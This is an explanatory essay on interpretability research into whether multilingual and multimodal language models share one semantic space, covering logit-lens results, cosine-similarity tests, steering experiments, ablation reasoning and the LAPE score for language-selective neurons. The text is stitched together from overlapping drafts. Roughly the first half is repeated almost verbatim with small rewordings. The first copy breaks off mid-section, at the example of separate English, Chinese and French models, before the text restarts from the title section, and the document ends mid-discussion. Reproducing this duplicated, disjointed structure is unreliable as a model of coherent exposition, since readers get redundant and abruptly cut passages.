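# Language-specific and modality-specific neurons as evidence against a single shared semantic space

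## The semantic hub hypothesis and what would count against it

The semantic hub hypothesis is that a language model's middle layers represent an English sentence, its Chinese translation and a picture of the same scene in similar ways, and that its last layers turn the result back into words. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) named the hypothesis in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* and tested it on text, computer code, images and sound. They took the name from the hub-and-spoke model of the brain in neuroscience. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) traces that model to work on semantic dementia, a disease centred on the anterior temporal lobe that impairs knowledge of meaning in every modality, or kind of input.

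Other researchers have found neurons in such models that respond to one language far more than to the rest, and some have damaged a model's performance in one language while sparing others by switching these neurons off. This may not rule out a single shared space, because a hub needs a way to convert every language into the shared representation and back, and language-specific neurons could do that.

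### Neurons, layers and hidden states

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. For every token it holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and it updates that vector layer by layer. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give the dimensions of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta: 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in the smallest version, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in the largest. The vector that the model holds for a token after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. A layer computes an increment and adds it to what is already there:

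new hidden state = old hidden state + f(old hidden states of this token and all earlier ones)

After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Llama-2) by comparing the hidden state with a stored vector for that token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

The function f has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward network, whose units are the neurons, then processes each token separately. In simplified form, a neuron updates the hidden state in two steps. It takes the dot product of the hidden state and a fixed vector to get a single number, its activation, and then adds a second fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the hidden state.

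Ablation means switching off chosen components of a model, usually by setting their activations to zero, and measuring the effect on its capabilities. If a capability gets worse, the model needed those components for it. High activity alone is weaker evidence of need, because a neuron can be active during a task that the model would perform just as well without it.

The logit lens decodes a model's hidden state before the last layer. The hidden state is a vector of the same length in every layer, so a researcher can take it from layer 20, for example, and compare it with the vocabulary as if layer 20 were the last. Wendler and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has Llama-2 translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. The last layer gives the right answer, "花", but in the middle layers the logit lens produces the English word "flower", which is not in the prompt.

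### From an English detour to a hub

Wendler and colleagues tested whether Llama-2, which Meta trained on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, uses English as an internal intermediate language. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word. For the Chinese prompts, they chose answers that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could use the logit lens to track the probability of each word from layer to layer. In the 80-layer model, the lens gives close to a random guess up to layer 40. The English word dominates from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word dominates from layer 71 on.

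Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama-2 hold concepts, and that these concepts lie nearer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw much more English in training. They did not conclude that the model translates its input into English, processes it in English and translates the result back. Hidden states in the middle layers point only weakly towards the vocabulary vectors (about 20% as strongly, on their measure, as a typical token's own vector does), and the logit lens cannot detect anything at right angles to those vectors.

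Wu and colleagues took this beyond single words and beyond language. Write M(w) for the hidden state that a model reaches on reading an input w. Let w be an English text, w′ its Chinese translation and u an unrelated Chinese text. The hypothesis then requires that

sim(M(w), M(w′)) > sim(M(w), M(u))

where sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They chose a comparison over a fixed threshold because raw similarities are hard to interpret in spaces of thousands of dimensions.

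Their second requirement is that a model's middle-layer states lie closer to the next word in its dominant language, the one that makes up most of the training text, than to the next word in the input language. For example, when a mostly English model reads the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", its state should be closer to "write" than to "写". Wu and colleagues also describe a rival possibility, in which a model divides its space into disjoint subspaces, one for each type of data, and processes each type separately.

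### Two tests and what they leave open

To test the first requirement, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations, and represented each sentence by the hidden state at its last token. They ran four models: Llama-2 and Llama-3, which are trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2, which is trained mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM, whose training languages are fairly balanced. The conference version of their paper reports similarities above 0.8 between translations. The gain over unrelated pairs is more informative, and it peaks at more than 0.2 in the middle layers. BLOOM also shows this gain, so the effect does not depend on one language dominating the training data.

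In the same test on 1,000 images with captions and 1,000 sounds with labels, matching pairs were again closer than mismatched ones, but the difference was only about 0.04 for images and 0.05 for sounds. By this measure, the evidence for a hub shared across languages is much stronger than for one shared across modalities.

There is also a gap in the comparison itself. Both w′ and u are Chinese. The English sentence has to be closer to its translation than to other Chinese sentences, but it may still be closer to every other English sentence than to either. A made-up example with three numbers per sentence shows how. Let the first number be common to all text, the second mark the language (2 for English, −2 for Chinese) and the third mark the meaning (1 or −1):

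- English sentence, first meaning: (10, 2, 1)
- its Chinese translation: (10, −2, 1)
- unrelated Chinese sentence: (10, −2, −1)
- unrelated English sentence: (10, 2, −1)

The English sentence passes because its cosine similarity is higher with its translation (0.92) than with the unrelated Chinese sentence (0.90). But it is most similar to the unrelated English sentence (0.98).

Real models seem to resemble this example. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They averaged each language's representations to find its centre. In layer 8, the middle of the model, 98 to 99% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language, almost as many as in the first and last layers. Martins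 and Dunn see this as a challenge to the idea that middle layers are language-neutral, and it is a good challenge to a strict version of that idea. It is much weaker evidence against the semantic hub hypothesis, because a shared space can also record which language a sentence is in. In the made-up example, sentences cluster by language even though meaning has its own coordinate that works identically in both languages.

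To test the second requirement, Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, 1,000 in total, each cut off before a word with a known English translation. In the early layers, the logit lens gives neither the Chinese word nor its translation a probability above chance. Between layers 17 and 31 of 32, the English word is clearly more probable than the Chinese one. The pattern reverses in Baichuan-2, whose middle layers favour Chinese when it reads English. BLOOM favours no language, and the tokens nearest to its middle-layer states are mostly symbols without clear meaning. Since BLOOM does well on the first test, a model can apparently have a hub that the logit lens cannot decode. The second test therefore measures how well the space can be decoded into one vocabulary, and only indirectly whether the space is shared.

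Two later studies make the apparent lean toward English harder to interpret. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several reading methods to the same hidden states, including the plain logit lens and a geometric method that ignores the vocabulary and fits a statistical model of where each language's hidden states usually lie. On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the plain lens gave English substantially more probability than the geometric method did, most visibly in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. There is no independent way to check which language a hidden state is in, so we can't tell which method is right. Still, some of the English found in the middle layers evidently comes from the method used to read them.

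In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching on texts that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, a state taken at layer 16 from a run that was translating into English usually switched the other run's output to English. A state from an unrelated text did this just as well as one from the same text. Patching began to transfer content one layer later. On a four-option reading test, copying the state for the same question gave an accuracy of 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17, while a state from a different question left accuracy near chance. A specific target language other than English was settled only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order. So at this position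 in the prompt, English first appears as the default output language, before any of the content is present.

### Interventions in the shared space

Similar hidden states could be a by-product of training and go unused by the later layers. To test this, Wu and colleagues altered the hidden states for one data type using material from another and observed the output.

In the language experiment they had Llama-3 continue 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. They took the difference between its hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17, multiplied it by five and added it at the same layer at the start of the text. If the space is shared, English words should shift the sentiment of Spanish or Chinese output about as well as native words do. Wu and colleagues conclude that they do. The scores, from an automatic sentiment classifier, give that conclusion thin support:

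| Language of the text | No steering | English words, towards positive | English words, towards negative | Native words, towards positive | Native words, towards negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.152 |

All four shifts produced by English words are smaller than the standard deviation across ten random seeds (0.022 to 0.032 in those conditions). In Chinese, steering with the native words for "good" moved sentiment in the wrong direction. English steering may match native steering here largely because neither has much effect.

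The experiment with images is far more convincing. Wu and colleagues gave Chameleon, a model that takes both text and pictures, an image made of two plain colours. At the positions of one colour only, and from a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the hidden states with a vector built by subtracting the vocabulary entry for the old colour from the entry for a new one. They then asked the model which two colours the image contained, and counted an answer as correct only if it named both the new colour and the one they had left alone. They required both because the vector might simply make the new colour's word more likely everywhere, in which case the model would also have got the untouched colour wrong. Over 48 combinations of red, green, blue and black, the success rate exceeded 80% at the best layers.

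The result was similar for code. In 159 cases where Llama-2 would have called the Python function "range" with one argument, adding the difference between the vocabulary vectors for "start" and "end" made it write two arguments up to 67% of the time.

The later layers of these models, then, can use a vector from the English vocabulary in place of the usual representation of an image patch or a piece of code. That would be surprising if these types of input occupied disjoint subspaces. But the colour experiment involved four colours, and the model always answered in text. The experiment tests how a model gets from images to words, which it could do without storing all its knowledge of images in the same place as its knowledge of words.

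### Three arrangements and four tasks

Suppose a model handles two languages, A and B, and can name the river that flows through Paris. A tester can ask the question in either language and request the answer in either, which makes four tasks: A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B. At least three internal arrangements could support all of them.

If everything is shared, the same components read, process and write both languages, and nothing belongs to A in particular.

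In a hub-and-spoke model, the fact about the river is stored in one place, the hub. An input spoke for A carries questions in A into the hub, and an output spoke carries answers out. B has its own pair of spokes.

With separate stores, the model holds the fact twice, once in a form that only language A's components can use and once in a form for language B. Crossing between the languages then requires a separate link for each direction. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) point out that a model needs only one decoder per output language if concepts are independent of language, but a translation circuit for each pair of input and output languages if every concept is bound to its language. For ten languages, that means ten decoders compared with ninety circuits.

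Now remove one part at a time, completely, and see which tasks survive.

| Part removed | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any part, if everything is shared | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| The hub | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Input spoke of A | fails | fails | works | works |
| Output spoke of A | fails | works | fails | works |
| Both spokes of A | fails | fails | fails | works |
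| Separate store of A | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Link from the store of A to the store of B | works | fails | works | works |

This is a toy version of a damage matrix, the table in which ablation studies report their results, with one row for each set of neurons removed and usually one column for each language tested. A test in language A normally uses text in A as both input and output, so the experimenter sees only the first and last columns above. Those two columns cannot distinguish between losing the input spoke of A, the output spoke of A and a whole separate store of A, because in all three cases the model fails in A and works in B.

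Perplexity, a standard measure in this work, has this limitation. It measures how badly a model predicts running text. Each token's negative log-likelihood is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats, and perplexity is the exponential of the average over the text. If that average rises by one nat, the correct token has become about 2.7 times less probable on average. Predicting the next word of a text in A is an A-to-A task, so a jump in perplexity for A, with B unharmed, fits a hub as well as it fits separate stores.

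Such a result is evidence against the pure form of the arrangement in which everything is shared. But damage comes in degrees. If the model saw little of A in training, its grasp of A may be fragile, and damage to a shared component could impair A severely and B only slightly. A fair test compares the loss with the loss from removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

The two cross-language columns separate an input spoke from an output spoke, but they are harder to fill in than they look. A language model reads each token it writes before writing the next, so writing more than one token in A also involves reading A, and losing A's input spoke will spoil longer answers in the B-to-A task too. Prompts can cause a similar problem. The translation prompts of Wendler and colleagues contain four worked examples, each with a word in both languages, so a model that could no longer read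 A would have trouble following the instructions for translating from B to A.

Losing both spokes of A gives the same result in all four columns as losing a separate store of A. An experimenter who selects neurons by their activity on text in A may well select both spokes at once. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenter has to test a fact that the model learned only from text in A, with both the question and the answer in B. If the model can answer, the experimenter removes the neurons selective for A and asks again. If the model has a hub, it should still answer, because the fact didn't depend on A's spokes once it was learned. If the model has separate stores, it should no longer be able to answer, because the fact had to reach B through a link from the store of A.

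Dumas and colleagues also tested for separate stores, without removing anything from the model. They averaged the hidden states for one concept from prompts in five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian). They then put the average into Llama 2 7B in place of the French word it was about to translate into Chinese. The Chinese word for the concept became more probable than it was with a state from a single language, whereas averaging should have garbled the concept if each language had its own version. Averaging also helped in every other model they tried, including Llama 2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B. Separate stores therefore look unlikely for simple words. Dumas and colleagues note that they tested only very simple concepts, not ones like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

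### A shared space and a shared mechanism

Wu and colleagues hypothesise that models "represent and process" different data types in a shared space. This combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first, a shared space, is that inputs with the same meaning have hidden states that are close together. The second, a shared mechanism, is that the same neurons and attention heads process those inputs.

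One neuron might activate on the English word "dog" and a different neuron on the Spanish "perro", with both adding the same vector to the hidden state. The two words would then have similar representations from that layer on, so the space would be shared, even though removing the first neuron would harm only English. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* offers an extreme case of the same thing.

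## The semantic hub hypothesis and what would count against it

The semantic hub hypothesis proposes that a single language model handles many languages and media by giving inputs with similar meanings similar representations in its middle layers. An English sentence, its Chinese translation and a picture of the same scene would all be represented similarly, and the last layers would turn the result back into words. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) named the hypothesis in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* and tested it on text, computer code, images and sound. They took the name from neuroscience, which has a hub-and-spoke model of the brain. As *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) recounts, that model grew out of work on semantic dementia, a disease centred on the anterior temporal lobe that impairs knowledge of meaning in every modality, or kind of input.

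Other researchers have found neurons in such models that respond far more to one language than to the rest, and some of them have impaired a model's ability in one language, but not in others, by switching off such neurons. These findings don't necessarily count against a single shared space, because a semantic hub would still need a way to convert every language into shared representations and back.

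### Neurons, layers and hidden states

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. For every token it holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and it updates that vector layer by layer. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give the dimensions of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta: 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in the smallest version, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in the largest. The vector that the model holds for a token after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. A layer computes an increment and adds it to what is already there:

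new hidden state = old hidden state + f(old hidden states of this token and all earlier ones)

After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the hidden state with that token's stored vector. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

The function f has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The units of this network are the neurons. In simplified form, a neuron takes the dot product of the hidden state and a fixed vector to get a single number, its activation. It then adds a second fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the hidden state.

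Ablation means switching off chosen components, usually by setting their outputs to zero, and measuring how much the model's performance drops. If a capability gets worse, the components were functionally necessary for it. High activity alone is weaker evidence, because a neuron can be active during a task that the model would perform just as well without it.

The logit lens is a way to decode a hidden state before the last layer. Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can take one from layer 20, for example, and compare it with the vocabulary as if layer 20 were the last. Wendler and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks Llama-2 to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. The last layer gives the right answer, "花", but in the middle layers the lens gives the English word "flower", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

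### From an English detour to a hub

Meta trained Llama-2 on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, and Wendler and colleagues tested whether the model uses English internally as an intermediate language. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word. For the Chinese prompts, they chose answers that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could track the probability of each word across layers. In the 80-layer model, the logit lens gave close to a random guess up to layer 40. The English word dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word dominated from layer 71 onward.

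The four researchers think the middle layers of Llama-2 hold concepts, and that these concepts lie nearer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much more English. They did not conclude that the model translates into English, does its work there and translates back, because a hidden state in the middle layers points only weakly towards the vocabulary vectors (about 20% as strongly, on their measure, as a typical token's own vector does). The lens cannot detect any part of the hidden state that lies at right angles to those vectors.

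Wu and colleagues took this beyond single words and beyond language. Write M(w) for the hidden state that a model reaches on reading an input w. Let w be an English text, w′ its Chinese translation and u an unrelated Chinese text. The hypothesis then requires that

sim(M(w), M(w′)) > sim(M(w), M(u))

where sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They chose a comparison over a fixed threshold because raw similarities are hard to interpret in spaces of thousands of dimensions.

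Their second requirement concerns the dominant language, the one that makes up most of the training text. When a mostly English model processes Chinese, its middle-layer representations should be closer to the English word for what comes next than to the Chinese word. After the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", the representation should be closer to "write" than to "写". They also describe an alternative, in which a model could divide its space into disjoint subspaces and process each type of data in its own subspace.

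### Two tests and what they leave open

To test the first requirement, Wu and colleagues used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and represented each sentence by the hidden state at its last token. They ran four models: Llama-2 and Llama-3, trained mostly on English; Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese; and BLOOM, whose training languages are fairly balanced. In the conference version of the paper, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report similarities above 0.8 between translations. The gain over unrelated pairs is more informative, and it peaks in the middle layers at more than 0.2. BLOOM also shows a gain, so the effect does not depend on one language dominating the training data.

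They repeated the test on 1,000 images with captions and 1,000 sounds with labels. Matching pairs were again closer than mismatched ones, but only by about 0.04 for images and 0.05 for sounds. By this measure, the evidence for a hub that spans languages is much stronger than the evidence for one that spans modalities.

There is also a gap in the comparison itself. Both w′ and u are Chinese. The English sentence has to be closer to its translation than to other Chinese sentences, but it may still be closer to every other English sentence than to either. A made-up example with three numbers per sentence shows how. Let the first number be common to all text, the second mark the language (2 for English, −2 for Chinese) and the third mark the meaning (1 or −1):

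- English sentence, first meaning: (10, 2, 1)
- its Chinese translation: (10, −2, 1)
- unrelated Chinese sentence: (10, −2, −1)
- unrelated English sentence: (10, 2, −1)

The English sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its translation and 0.90 with the unrelated Chinese sentence, so it passes. Its similarity with the unrelated English sentence is 0.98.

Real models seem to look rather like this. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and ran them through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They averaged the representations of each language to find its centre. In layer 8, the middle of the model, 98 to 99% of sentences were nearest to the centre of their own language, almost as many as in the first and last layers. Martins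 and Dunn argue that this challenges the idea of language-neutral middle layers. The result is good evidence against a strict version of that idea, but much weaker evidence against the hub hypothesis, because a shared space can also record which language a sentence is in. In the made-up example, sentences cluster by language, yet meaning has its own coordinate that works identically in both languages.

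To test the second requirement, Wu and colleagues gave 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia to Llama-3, cutting each off before a word with a known English translation. In the early layers, the logit lens finds neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation above chance. After layer 17, and until layer 31 of 32, the English word is clearly more probable than the Chinese one. Baichuan-2 shows the reverse pattern, with its middle layers leaning towards Chinese when it reads English. BLOOM doesn't lean towards any language, and the tokens nearest to its middle-layer states are mostly symbols without clear meaning. Since BLOOM does well on the first test, a model can apparently have a hub that the logit lens cannot detect. The second test directly measures how easily the space can be read in one vocabulary, and only indirectly whether the space is shared.

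*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) makes the apparent bias toward English in the middle layers harder to interpret. It applied several reading methods to the same hidden states, including the plain logit lens and a geometric method that ignores the vocabulary and fits a statistical model of where each language's hidden states usually lie. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English substantially more probability than the geometric method did, most visibly in models with middling multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. There is no independent way to check which language a hidden state is "really" in, so we can't tell which method is right, but some of the English found in the middle layers evidently comes from the method used to read them.

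Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching on texts that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, copying the layer 16 state from a run that was translating into English usually switched the other run's output to English, and a state from an unrelated text worked just as well. Content appeared one layer later. On a four-option reading test, copying the state for the same question gave an accuracy of 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17, while a state from a different question left accuracy near chance. A specific target language other than English settled only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order. This suggests that, at this position in the prompt, English first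 appears as a default output language, before the content is present.

### Interventions in the shared space

Similar hidden states could be a by-product of training that later layers do not use. To test this, Wu and colleagues altered the hidden states for one data type using material from another and checked whether the output changed.

In the language experiment they had Llama-3 continue 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. They took the difference between its hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17, multiplied it by five and added it at the same layer at the start of the text. If the space is shared, English words should shift the sentiment of Spanish or Chinese output about as well as native words do. Wu and colleagues conclude that they do. The scores, from an automatic sentiment classifier, give that conclusion thin support:

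| Language of the text | No steering | English words, towards positive | English words, towards negative | Native words, towards positive | Native words, towards negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.152 |

All four shifts produced by English words are smaller than the standard deviation across ten random seeds, which ranges from 0.022 to 0.032 in those conditions. In Chinese, steering towards positive with native words made sentiment more negative. English steering may work as well as native steering here largely because neither has much effect.

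The image experiment is far more convincing. Wu and colleagues gave Chameleon, a model that takes both text and pictures, an image made of two plain colours. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the hidden states at the positions of one colour with a vector made by subtracting the vocabulary entry for that colour from the entry for a new one. Then they asked the model which two colours the image contained. An answer counted as correct only if it named both the new colour and the colour they had left alone. Without the second requirement, a vector that simply made the new colour's word more likely everywhere might have passed the test, even if it also caused the model to misname the untouched colour. Over 48 combinations of red, green, blue and black, the success rate exceeded 80% at the best layer.

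The result was similar for code. The test used 159 single-argument calls to the Python function "range". Adding the difference between the vocabulary vectors for "start" and "end" to the hidden state at the opening bracket made Llama-2 write the two-argument form in up to 67% of them.

The later layers of these models can therefore use a vector from the English vocabulary in place of one for an image patch or a piece of code. That would be surprising if the models represented English, images and code in disjoint subspaces. But the colour experiment used only four colours, and the model always answered in text. It tests how the model gets from images to words, and a model could do this without keeping all its knowledge of images in the same place as its knowledge of words.

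### Three arrangements and four tasks

Suppose a model handles two languages, A and B, and can correctly answer which river flows through Paris. A tester can ask the question in either language and request the answer in either, which gives four tasks: A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B. At least three internal arrangements could support all four.

If everything is shared, the same components read, process and write both languages, and nothing belongs to A in particular.

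In a hub-and-spoke model, the fact about the river is stored once, in the hub. An input spoke for language A carries questions in A into the hub, and an output spoke carries answers out in A. Language B has its own pair of spokes.

With separate stores, the model holds the fact twice, once in a form that only language A's components can use and once in a form for language B's. Going from one language to the other then requires a link between the stores for each direction. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model needs one decoder per output language if concepts are independent of language, but a translation circuit for each pair of input and output languages if every concept is bound to its language. For ten languages, the first case requires ten decoders and the second requires ninety circuits.

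Now remove one part at a time, completely, and see which tasks survive.

| Part removed | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any part, if everything is shared | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| The hub | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Input spoke of A | fails | fails | works | works |
| Output spoke of A | fails | works | fails | works |
| Both spokes of A | fails | fails | fails | works |
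| Separate store of A | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Link from the store of A to the store of B | works | fails | works | works |

The table above is a toy version of a damage matrix, which has one row for each set of neurons removed and, usually, one column for each language tested. One column per language is too few, because a test in language A normally uses text in A as both input and output. The experimenter therefore sees only the first and last columns above, where A fails and B works whether the damage removed A's input spoke, A's output spoke or a separate store of A.

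Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts running text, has this limitation. Each token's negative log-likelihood is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats, and perplexity is the exponential of the average over the text. If that average rises by one nat, the correct token has become about 2.7 times less probable on average. Predicting the next word of a text in A is an A-to-A task, so a jump in perplexity for A but not B is as consistent with a hub as with separate stores.

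Such a result is evidence against the pure form of the arrangement, in which everything is shared. But damage comes in degrees. If the model saw little of A in training, its performance in A may be fragile, and damaging a shared component could make it fail in A while only slightly impairing it in B. A fair test compares the drop in A's performance with the drop after removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

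The two cross-language columns separate an input spoke from an output spoke, but filling them in is harder than it looks from the table. A language model takes each token it writes as input for the next, so after the first token, writing in A also involves reading A. Losing the input spoke of A will therefore also degrade longer answers in the B-to-A task. The prompt for that task can also contain text in A. The translation prompts of Wendler and colleagues contain four worked examples, each with a word in both languages, so a model that could no longer read A would have trouble with the B-to-A examples.

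Losing both spokes of A gives the same result in all four columns as losing a separate store of A, and an experimenter who selects neurons by their activity on text in A may well select both spokes at once. To distinguish the two cases, the experimenter can use a fact that the model learned only from text in A, and ask for it in B, with the answer in B. If the model can answer, the experimenter removes the neurons selective for A and asks again. If the model has a hub, it should still answer, since the fact no longer depends on A's spokes once learned. If it has separate stores, the answer had to come through a link from the store of A, so the model should fail once that store is removed.

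Dumas and colleagues also tested for separate stores, without removing anything from the model. They took the hidden states for one concept from prompts in five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian), averaged them, and put the average into Llama 2 7B in place of the French word it was about to translate into Chinese. The correct Chinese word became more probable than it was with a state from a single language, whereas averaging should have blurred the concept if each language had its own version of it. Averaging also helped in the other models they tried, including Llama 2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B. Separate stores therefore look unlikely for simple words, but Dumas and colleagues note that they tried only very simple concepts, and nothing like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

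### A shared space and a shared mechanism

Wu and colleagues hypothesise that models "represent and process" different data types in a shared space. This combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. One is that inputs with the same meaning have hidden states that are close together (a shared space), and the other is that the same neurons and attention heads process those inputs (a shared mechanism).

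If one neuron activates on the English word "dog" and another on the Spanish "perro", and both add the same vector to the hidden state, the two words have similar representations from that layer on. The space is then shared, even though removing the first neuron harms only English. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) includes an extreme case, with separate English, Chinese and French models, each trained on only one language. These models have no components in common, yet their representations share an internal structure. They share a layout, like two maps of a city drawn at different angles, whereas the cosine test on a single model requires the same coordinates.

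Conversely, an attention head that copies a name from earlier in the text could serve every language equally, even if the hidden states of those languages are far apart. Brain research has the same problem. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) points out that activity in the same large regions is compatible with both shared and distinct computations.

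Cosine similarity and the logit lens provide evidence about the representation space, while ablation provides evidence about the mechanism. If a neuron is selective for Spanish and ablating it makes the model's Spanish worse, that is evidence that Spanish does not run entirely on shared components. To count against the hub, an ablation would have to remove meaning but preserve form. The model would still copy Spanish words correctly and write grammatical Spanish, but it would fail tasks that depend on what the words mean, while still succeeding at the same tasks in English. Damage to a spoke should instead impair the processing of Spanish input or the production of Spanish output, leaving the knowledge available through other languages.

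## Recordings of which neurons respond to one language

To find one language's neurons before removing them, experimenters usually run text in several languages through a model, record every neuron's activation on every token, and pick out the neurons that are much more active for that language than for the others. Many papers call these neurons "language-specific", but "language-selective" is safer because a recording shows only when a neuron is active.

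### Scoring neurons by how often they fire

In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which many later studies use or try to improve on. Calculating it takes three steps.

The first step is to measure each neuron's firing rate for each language, which is the share of that language's tokens on which the neuron fires, meaning its activation is above zero. Tang and colleagues measured this on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire on 60% of French tokens, 15% of Spanish tokens and 5% of English tokens.

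The second step divides each rate by the sum of all the rates, so that the results add up to 1. The sum here is 0.80, which gives 0.75 for French, 0.1875 for Spanish and 0.0625 for English.

The third step takes the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares, then

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)

The score in the example is 0.216 + 0.314 + 0.173 = 0.70 nats. A low score means the neuron is selective. A neuron that fired only for French would score 0, and one that fired at equal rates for all three languages would score ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three languages.

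Dividing by the sum discards how active the neuron is overall. A neuron with rates of 0.6%, 0.15% and 0.05% would also score 0.70, though it hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore require a minimum firing rate as well as a score in the lowest 1%. The minimum is the 95th percentile of all rates in the model, which is 0.515 in the largest Llama-2 model. The example neuron would exceed it only for French, at 0.60, and so would count only as a French neuron.

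### Selective neurons in Llama-2

The largest Llama-2 has 2.29 million neurons, so the lowest 1% comes to about 23,000. Tang and colleagues compared seven languages. Only 836 of the selected neurons are assigned to English, while Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese have between 4,980 and 6,154 each. These counts add up to about 34,500, more than the number of neurons selected, because a neuron can pass the minimum rate in more than one language. Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, have about a quarter of their neurons in common.

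Language-specific neurons are concentrated near both ends of the model. The second of the 80 layers has about 7,000 of them, while layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each. The number then climbs gradually, and each of the last four layers has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues also ran translations of the same questions through the model and measured how similar their representations were at each layer. Similarity rises quickly in the first layers, peaks where language-specific neurons are rare, and falls towards the end.

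They conclude that the first layers convert each language into a shared space and that the last layers convert the result into the output language's vocabulary. The recordings fit this hub-and-spoke arrangement well. But the two curves would look much the same if the selective neurons only detected which language was present, while attention and less selective neurons did the converting.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the count for English is low because a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. English text may also need less conversion if the shared space lies close to English, as the logit lens results of Wendler and colleagues suggest for Llama-2. Consistent with this, *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports markedly fewer language-selective neurons in the first layers for Dutch and Italian, whose representations start out near those of English.

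The score itself may also be responsible. Suppose a neuron fires on only 5% of English tokens but on 60% of tokens in each of the six other languages. A low firing rate is then a good sign that the text is English. Yet the neuron's LAPE is 1.84 nats, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages, so the method discards it.

### Other ways to choose the neurons

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, tested how well each neuron's activation identifies the language of a text. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged the neuron's activation over each text. To find German neurons, for example, they measured how well this average separated German texts from the rest. Their score, average precision, equals 1 if the neuron's average activation is higher on every German text than on any text in another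 language. They kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, which are unusually inactive on German.

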